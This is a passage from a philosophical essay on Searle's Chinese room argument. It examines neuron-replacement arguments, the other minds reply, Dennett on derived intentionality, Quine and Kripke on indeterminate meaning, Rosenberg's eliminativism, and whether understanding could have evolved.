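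Seth uses this point against replacement arguments. He suggests that some neurons fire to clear away their own waste products. If so, a chip could fully replace one of them only if it also had a metabolism, and silicon is poorly suited to that. A replacement might also have to give off nitric oxide and contribute to the electrical rhythms that Godfrey-Smith emphasises. A device that did all this might be very like a living cell.

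Otto's synron is already partly of this kind, because it releases real neurotransmitters. In 2022 Ting Wang and colleagues reported a simple device that does something similar. It detects dopamine with a carbon sensor, processes the signal electronically, and releases dopamine from a gel in response. It exchanged chemical signals with rat cells in a dish, but it handles only one chemical and is very far from doing everything a neuron does.

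Chalmers's principle could be true even if only biological material can support consciousness. As Mogensen points out, the principle does not imply that silicon systems with our organisation are possible. The laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. In that case, the principle would not give us a reason to expect a conscious computer.

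This objection is strong against the step-by-step argument, but it doesn't show that the simulated brain lacks understanding. The engineers' difficulties are greatest in the middle of the series, when the replacements have to feed, signal to and clean up after living neighbours. At the end no living neighbours remain in the brain, so a program only has to represent the chemistry, not reproduce it. Even if the objection blocks the gradual route from the brain to the simulation, a simulation reached in some other way might still understand. Seth's doubt that it would be conscious has to rest on his broader view about life.

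A functionalist can also question how much this matters. People who understand Chinese still understand it when they have a fever, drink several cups of coffee or lose many neurons. A chip that released slightly too little nitric oxide would change Otto's brain, but probably less than a bad night's sleep would. He would no longer be an exact duplicate of his former self, and he might answer some questions differently, but he could still understand them.

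### Does a loss along the way require dualism?

Someone who thinks Otto's understanding fades as he loses his neurons need not be a dualist. Otto's brain changes physically at every stage, so they can say his understanding depends on the cells he is losing. The gold coin likewise lost nothing non-physical when it turned to lead.

A sudden loss does not require dualism either. If Otto stops understanding when the clerk takes over one particular neuron, a physical difference still accompanies the mental one. The view is hard to believe for the reason Chalmers gives, since it makes a person's whole grasp of a language depend on one cell whose replacement affects nothing else. But a dualist who thought the soul departed at that moment would also have to explain why it left then.

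Someone who accepts either kind of loss can still hold that understanding has effects, even though Otto behaves the same without it. If a garage replaces a car's petrol engine with an electric motor and the car drives as before, burning petrol still moved it before the change. Likewise, Otto's understanding could have produced his answers while he had it, and the clerk's valves could produce them afterwards.

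Searle's patient, by contrast, has a new thought, because he wants to cry out that he is going blind. If surgeons replace his neurons one at a time with chips that have the same effects, his remaining neurons fire exactly as they would if he could see. Chalmers objects that this leaves no room in the system for the new thought. If a different thought requires a difference in how the brain is working, this thought cannot be in the brain, and only a strong kind of dualist could put it somewhere else. A physicalist could insist that the same pattern of firing *is* the thought of red in a brain of neurons and the thought of going blind in a brain that is partly silicon. This would not be a contradiction, but she would have to explain why a change of material should turn one thought into another that fits the patient's situation so well.

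Searle can avoid this by changing the case. He describes the chips as duplicating what the whole nervous system does, and does not say that each chip copies one neuron. The patient's remaining neurons might then fire differently, in a way that amounts to panic, while the chips control his voice without responding to them. That would be horrible but entirely physical, much like being paralysed while someone else speaks for you. But this is no longer a neuron-by-neuron replacement, so it does not show what would happen to Otto.

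## Could it be that human brains do not understand either?

Most people who use the parity argument assume that Chinese speakers understand Chinese. They infer that if Searle's reasoning implies otherwise, it must be flawed. But someone might instead accept the reasoning and conclude that human brains understand nothing.

The suggestion that human brains do not understand can mean two things. Some mean that we cannot know whether other people understand, because we observe only what they say and do, though everyone may in fact understand. Others mean that nobody, including oneself, has the kind of understanding that Searle denies to computers. Only this more radical claim would make the simulated brain and a Chinese speaker equal, since neither would have that kind of understanding.

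### How do we know that other people understand?

AI researchers at Yale asked Searle how we know that other people understand Chinese, an objection he calls the other minds reply. They argued that we know this only from people's behaviour. Since a computer could in principle pass the same behavioural tests, they concluded that anyone who credits people with understanding must also credit the computer with it.

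Turing (1950) had made a similar argument when he proposed what we now call the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this means you can be sure that a machine or a person thinks only by being that machine or person. He allowed that this view, solipsism, might be the most logical one, but said it makes conversation difficult, since A will believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the opposite. Instead of constantly arguing about it, he wrote, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

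Turing also pointed out that teachers already use oral examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has only memorized it. In his example, an examiner asks a poet why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The poet answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the poet explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could sustain answers like these.

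As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Turing claimed only that we would be justified in saying that such a machine thinks, and did not say what thinking is. Searle relies on this difference in his short answer to the other minds reply. He says the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. If a program and its output can exist without understanding, understanding must be something more, however we detect it. He adds that cognitive science has to presuppose that minds are real and knowable, just as physics presupposes physical objects.

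Searle is right to separate the two issues. A banknote might pass every test a shopkeeper has and still be forged. But his answer assumes that the Chinese room has already shown that programs can run without understanding, and it doesn't explain why we may presuppose minds in people but not in machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the answer may be too short. Presuppositions are sometimes false. If we presuppose that people have minds because this helps us predict them and get along with them, the same might be true of computers. And if aliens talked to us, it would be rude, and perhaps risky, to wait for a brain scan or a post-mortem before deciding that they understood.

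Searle could give a fuller answer to the other minds reply by drawing on his discussion of apes and dogs elsewhere in the paper. He thinks we find it natural to say that they have mental states partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because we can see that they are physically similar to us, with eyes, noses and skin. Both reasons apply even more strongly to other people, so our evidence about their minds is not only behavioural. The simulated brain behaves as we do but is made of different material. How much this should lower our confidence that it understands depends on whether the material matters, which the other minds reply cannot settle.

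In 2002, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt went further than Turing, saying it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does, because we can see exactly how the machine works. That would follow if, as they thought, understanding words consisted of having linked them through the senses to the things they apply to. Searle would say that however closely we inspect those links, we won't find any understanding.

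Now that machines can converse, the question is practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT, when asked in 2024, said it understood English words, but when asked soon afterwards about Searle's argument, said that the argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither answer is good evidence, since a system trained on human writing might produce both whether or not it understood anything. The encyclopedia suggests that if machines come to use language as well as we do in every context, we will have no test for "real" understanding and no practical use for the idea. For example, it would not help us decide which machine to consult about an illness, though there might still be a fact about which machines understood.

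Nothing here shows that people do not understand. Someone who demands certainty will end up not knowing whether her neighbour understands Chinese, which is different from knowing that he doesn't. It would also take a different kind of argument to cast doubt on her own understanding.

### Is our own intentionality derived?

Searle grants computers only derived intentionality, like that of ink marks. Defenders of machine minds usually answer that some machines have original intentionality. As Nanay (2006) remarks, Dennett took the more surprising approach of arguing that human intentionality is derived too.

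Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, starts with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the coin detector into a certain state, which we might take to mean "this is a quarter". If a metal slug sets off the same state, the detector has made a mistake. Suppose somebody then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa sets off the same state because it has the same size, weight and metal as the American coin. The state could now mean "this is a quarter-balboa", in which case accepting an American quarter would be the mistake. Dennett says this depends on whether someone in Panama chose the machine because it would accept balboas, so the meaning can change without any change inside the detector.

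Searle could accept all of this, since the detector is an artefact. But Dennett then imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You have yourself frozen in a capsule and build a robot to protect it until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and it may take up projects you never thought of. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, its plans are about things only because of your purposes. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes human bodies as survival machines that natural selection has built for our genes. If so, Dennett argues, we are like the robot, and our intentionality is derived too.

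An obvious weakness of the comparison is that you have purposes to pass on to the robot, whereas genes and natural selection have none. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. But then our thoughts do not borrow their meaning from anyone else's. Meaning cannot always come from earlier meaning, or there would never have been any. If it can arise from a history in which nobody meant anything, our thoughts seem to have it originally. Nanay argues that Dennett misunderstands how natural selection works. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) distinguishes several claims that Dennett seems to make, including that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no original intentionality at all, and argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts.

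Dennett has a better case for his claim that nothing beyond a state's history and use settles exactly what it means. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The signal from its eye may have meant "fly" and been wrong, or meant "small dark moving thing" and been right. Where the biology supports both readings equally, Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about which is correct, and he says the same about us.

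Dennett's view puts a speaker and a simulation of her brain on the same level by crediting both with the only kind of understanding he thinks there is. The speaker still knows what happened to the hamburger, but she has no special authority about what her thoughts mean, and in some cases there is no precise answer about what they mean. Searle would find this intolerable, but it is much less drastic than saying that nobody understands anything.

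### Could there be no fact about what anyone means?

Two famous arguments extend this doubt to ordinary words, but Dennett needs neither of them. According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the only link between his view and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine's is that anyone who rejects Dennett's view will also reject Quine's.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who is learning an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to translate "the same as". If he translates it as "part of the same animal as", the "rabbit part" reading still fits everything the speaker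 says. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit all the evidence, and that there would be no further fact about which was right.

If we gave the simulated brain a suitable body, any translation that fitted the speaker's behaviour would fit the computer's equally well. By Quine's standards, "hamburger" would then have the same indeterminate meaning for both. Quine had to accept that there is no fact about whether you mean hamburgers or parts of hamburgers, though he did not conclude that conversation is impossible or that nobody knows Chinese. In 1987 Searle replied that he knows perfectly well that he means rabbits and not rabbit parts. He thought Quine had unintentionally refuted his own assumption that meaning depends only on what outsiders can observe.

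Saul Kripke found a more radical doubt in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and set it out in a book of 1982. Suppose that you have never added any number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that until now you have used "plus" to mean another operation, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

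Every sum you have done so far fits both plus and quus. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5, and the sceptic asks what fact about you makes that answer wrong. If you reply that you were following a rule, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them all, he can ask the same question about what you meant by "counting". If you reply that you were always disposed to answer 125, he can point out that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what you would have said doesn't settle what you should have said.

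On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about a person considered in isolation settles what she means. We say that somebody means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough for us to treat her as adding. By that standard, we could treat a simulated speaker the same way. Kripke himself saw a difference, because he thought a machine counts as malfunctioning only in relation to what its designer intended. But the sceptic can also ask what settles the designer's intentions, so appealing to them doesn't separate the machine from the human speaker.

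A drawback of this view is that an answer is right or wrong only by comparison with a community, and if the whole community went wrong together, it is hard to see what would make it wrong. Those who explain meaning by history can reject this view. On Millikan's account, the history of a brain mechanism can determine what counts as its working correctly, even in new cases. If she is right, there is a fact about what the speaker means, and that fact may carry over to the simulated brain.

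### Are brain states about nothing?

Eliminativists deny that people have beliefs and desires. Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, accepts that we are conscious but denies that anything in the brain is about anything. Much of his evidence comes from rats. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, fire when a rat is in a particular place. They combine signals from neighbouring cells that respond to things like the rat's speed and direction. By recording which cells fire, and in what order, neuroscientists can tell where the rat is and predict its path. Rosenberg says that they find nothing like the statement "the food is on the left", only neurons firing in a certain order and with a certain strength. Human brains contain the same types of cell in a similar arrangement, so he infers that we have no beliefs about our surroundings either.

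If he is right, neither the speaker nor the simulation has thoughts about hamburgers. Nobody can then dismiss the conclusion that brains don't understand as absurd.

Rosenberg's evidence doesn't show that brain states lack content. Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, objects that a state can be directed at something without making a statement about it, as a pointing finger is. The rat's cells fire in a way that depends on where it is, and they guide it to the food. Many philosophers would call this a simple case of a brain state being about a place. Rosenberg concedes that theories of this kind came close to succeeding, but he thinks they explain only the illusion that brain states have content. It is hard to see what more he would require for real content, unless it must have the form of a sentence.

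It also matters which kind of eliminativism someone accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* distinguishes two. In the first, mental terms such as "understanding" refer to nothing, like the word "demon", which would mean that nobody has ever understood Chinese. In the second, they refer to real brain states that neuroscientists will learn to describe better. Chinese speakers would then understand Chinese, and we could still ask whether a computer could be in the same state.

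Rosenberg defends the more extreme kind and accepts its consequences. *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science* (Van Woudenberg, 2020) reviews the book in which Rosenberg rejects histories that explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, such as accounts of why Hitler declared war on the United States. The blog post *A Guide to Reality, Part 13* quotes an earlier book in which he says that science makes us deny "that we have any purposes at all".

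### Does the denial of meaning refute itself?

Many critics think that Rosenberg cannot even state his view without contradicting it:

1. He says that no thought or sentence has any content.
2. A sentence can be true only if it has content, because there must be some way the world has to be for it to be true.
3. So, if what he says is true, his own sentence has content.
4. But then what he says is false.

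Rosenberg can't defend his view by saying that sentences have content although thoughts do not. The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued in 1990 that the best arguments against the content of thoughts work just as well against the content of words. Rosenberg accepts this, so he has to explain how language works if no sentence is about anything.

Rosenberg starts from signalling games, which David Lewis invented and Brian Skyrms developed. In one such game, a monkey sees either a leopard or an eagle and makes one of two calls. A second monkey, who sees neither, then climbs a tree or hides under a bush. Climbing is safe only from leopards, and hiding only from eagles. If both monkeys act at random, the second chooses correctly half the time. But if whatever worked tends to be repeated, they can settle on one call for leopards and the other for eagles. Nobody has to intend this, and it doesn't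 matter which call goes with which animal. Skyrms showed that such systems can evolve among creatures as simple as microorganisms. Rosenberg thinks that human language is a much more elaborate product of the same process, and that his own sentences influence what people do without being about anything. One might again ask why a call that spread because it goes with leopards is not about leopards.

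His other answer concerns truth. On deflationary theories, to say that "snow is white" is true is only to say that snow is white, and the word "true" does not name a property. Boghossian replies that an eliminativist needs a richer idea of truth to claim that ordinary-looking sentences cannot be true or false. Rosenberg answers that no theory of truth is secure enough to be used against him, since philosophers still haven't solved the liar paradox ("This sentence is false" is false if it is true, and true if it is false). He suggests looking for whatever real property successful scientific theories share, and calls it "eurt", "true" spelled backwards.

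The charge of self-refutation does not quite prove that we have meaningful thoughts. A claim can be impossible to state truthfully and still describe how things once were. For example, nobody can truthfully write "There are no sentences", but there were none before there was language. Rosenberg can reply that he is only producing sounds and marks, and that his critics wrongly assume he is stating something.

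But this defence leaves him unable to give anyone a reason to agree with him. A reason is normally something that, if true, makes a conclusion more likely to be true. If his sentences only cause people to behave in certain ways, they might get readers to repeat his view without showing that it is correct. The same problem arises for anyone who uses the parity argument to conclude that brains understand nothing, because if that conclusion were right, nobody could have learned it by understanding the premises.

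### Does experience give words their meaning?

Searle's allies answer all these doubts more directly, by saying that we can tell from our own experience that we mean something. Terence Horgan and John Tienson give an example that Rosenberg discusses at length. The sentence "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" sounds like nonsense at first. Once you are reminded that "to dog" can mean to follow, you can hear it as saying that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. The sounds are the same but the experience is different, and Horgan and Tienson think that the difference is the experience of meaning. In 2013 Horgan concluded that the real lesson of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires conscious states that are about things by their nature.

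If so, Kripke's sceptic is asking for a fact about what it is like to mean plus. That fact would distinguish the speaker from the simulation only if the simulation had no experiences, and Chalmers thinks it would have the same experiences as the speaker.

Rosenberg explains the dogs differently. He says you just have different mental images on the second hearing. "Visiting relatives can be boring", for example, might call up a long drive on one reading and a crowded sofa on the other. This can't be the full explanation, because people understand sentences about prime numbers without picturing anything, and two people with quite different images can understand a sentence in the same way. But this is a problem for Horgan too, because if experiences differ so much between people who understand the same thing, experience seems unlikely to be what fixes the meaning.

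The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7. You have the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14, but the rest of your mind works normally and you answer 12. Arguably, you understood the question even though you had the wrong experience. Kripke's sceptic also objects that no feeling could contain the answers to infinitely many sums. Suppose that meaning plus felt different from meaning quus, a function that matches plus for smaller numbers but gives 5 for 68 and 57. Something would still have to connect the feeling of meaning plus with the correct sum, 125.

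Searle thinks we cannot be mistaken in believing that we are conscious. In a 1995 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he called it self-refuting to deny that we have conscious states. Most things can seem different from how they are, he argued, but if it consciously seems to me that I am conscious, then I am.

This is a good argument about consciousness, but not about understanding. People can feel that they understand something when they don't, as when they dream of a brilliant proof and wake up to find that it was nonsense. In the same exchange, Searle insists that the clerk does not understand Chinese at all, "whether conscious or unconscious", so he cannot hold that understanding is only the feeling of understanding. Our best evidence that we understand a language includes what we can do with it, such as explaining a word, noticing that a story makes no sense, or following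 directions to a restaurant we have never visited. That evidence is very strong, but a simulated brain with a suitable body could provide much of it too.

### Why would understanding have evolved?

If people do understand, there must be some account of how they came to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty here for Searle:

1. Natural selection favours a mental ability only if it makes some difference to how creatures behave.
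2. According to Searle, a system without understanding could behave in every situation just like one that understands.
3. So understanding gives a creature no advantage over one that merely processes information.
4. So natural selection cannot have favoured understanding.

This does not show that people lack understanding, since living things have many features that selection never favoured. But it would be odd if something so important to us had made no difference to our ancestors' survival.

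Searle's best reply is to reject the third step. Natural selection acts only on differences between creatures that exist. A plastic pump can do the work of a heart, but selection still favoured hearts for pumping blood because none of our ancestors' competitors had plastic pumps. None had brains made of water pipes either. If our ancestors' brains used understanding to produce flexible behaviour, and their relatives who understood less coped less well, selection could favour understanding even though a computer might have produced such behaviour without it.

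Searle says something similar about consciousness in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He cites patients of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield who had epileptic seizures while walking, driving or playing the piano. They carried on, apparently unconscious, but only mechanically. Searle infers that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible and creative. The cases give his view some support, though a seizure disrupts much else in the brain besides consciousness.

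This reply works only if understanding has effects. If Sepetyi is right that conscious states, as Searle describes them, do nothing, Searle has to say that understanding is a by-product. The redness of blood is a by-product in this sense, because blood is red only because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, is red, and the redness itself didn't help anyone survive. Perhaps selection favoured a certain brain chemistry because it controlled the body well, and understanding came with it. That would explain how understanding arose, but it would be a matter of luck that the creatures who use words correctly also know what the words mean.

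Functionalists avoid the problem because they think that a brain with the right organisation understands, so selection for the organisation is also selection for understanding. Eliminativists have to explain only the illusion of understanding. Rosenberg thinks that treating one another as if they had beliefs and desires greatly helped early humans on the African savanna to predict what others would do and to cooperate. A simpler explanation of why this worked so well is that the others did have beliefs and desires. He answers that false theories can be useful, as Ptolemy's astronomy was for over a thousand years, until astronomers had a better theory. But neuroscientists cannot yet predict from a Chinese speaker's neurons what she will say about the man and his burnt hamburger, whereas anyone who assumes that she understood the story can make a good guess.
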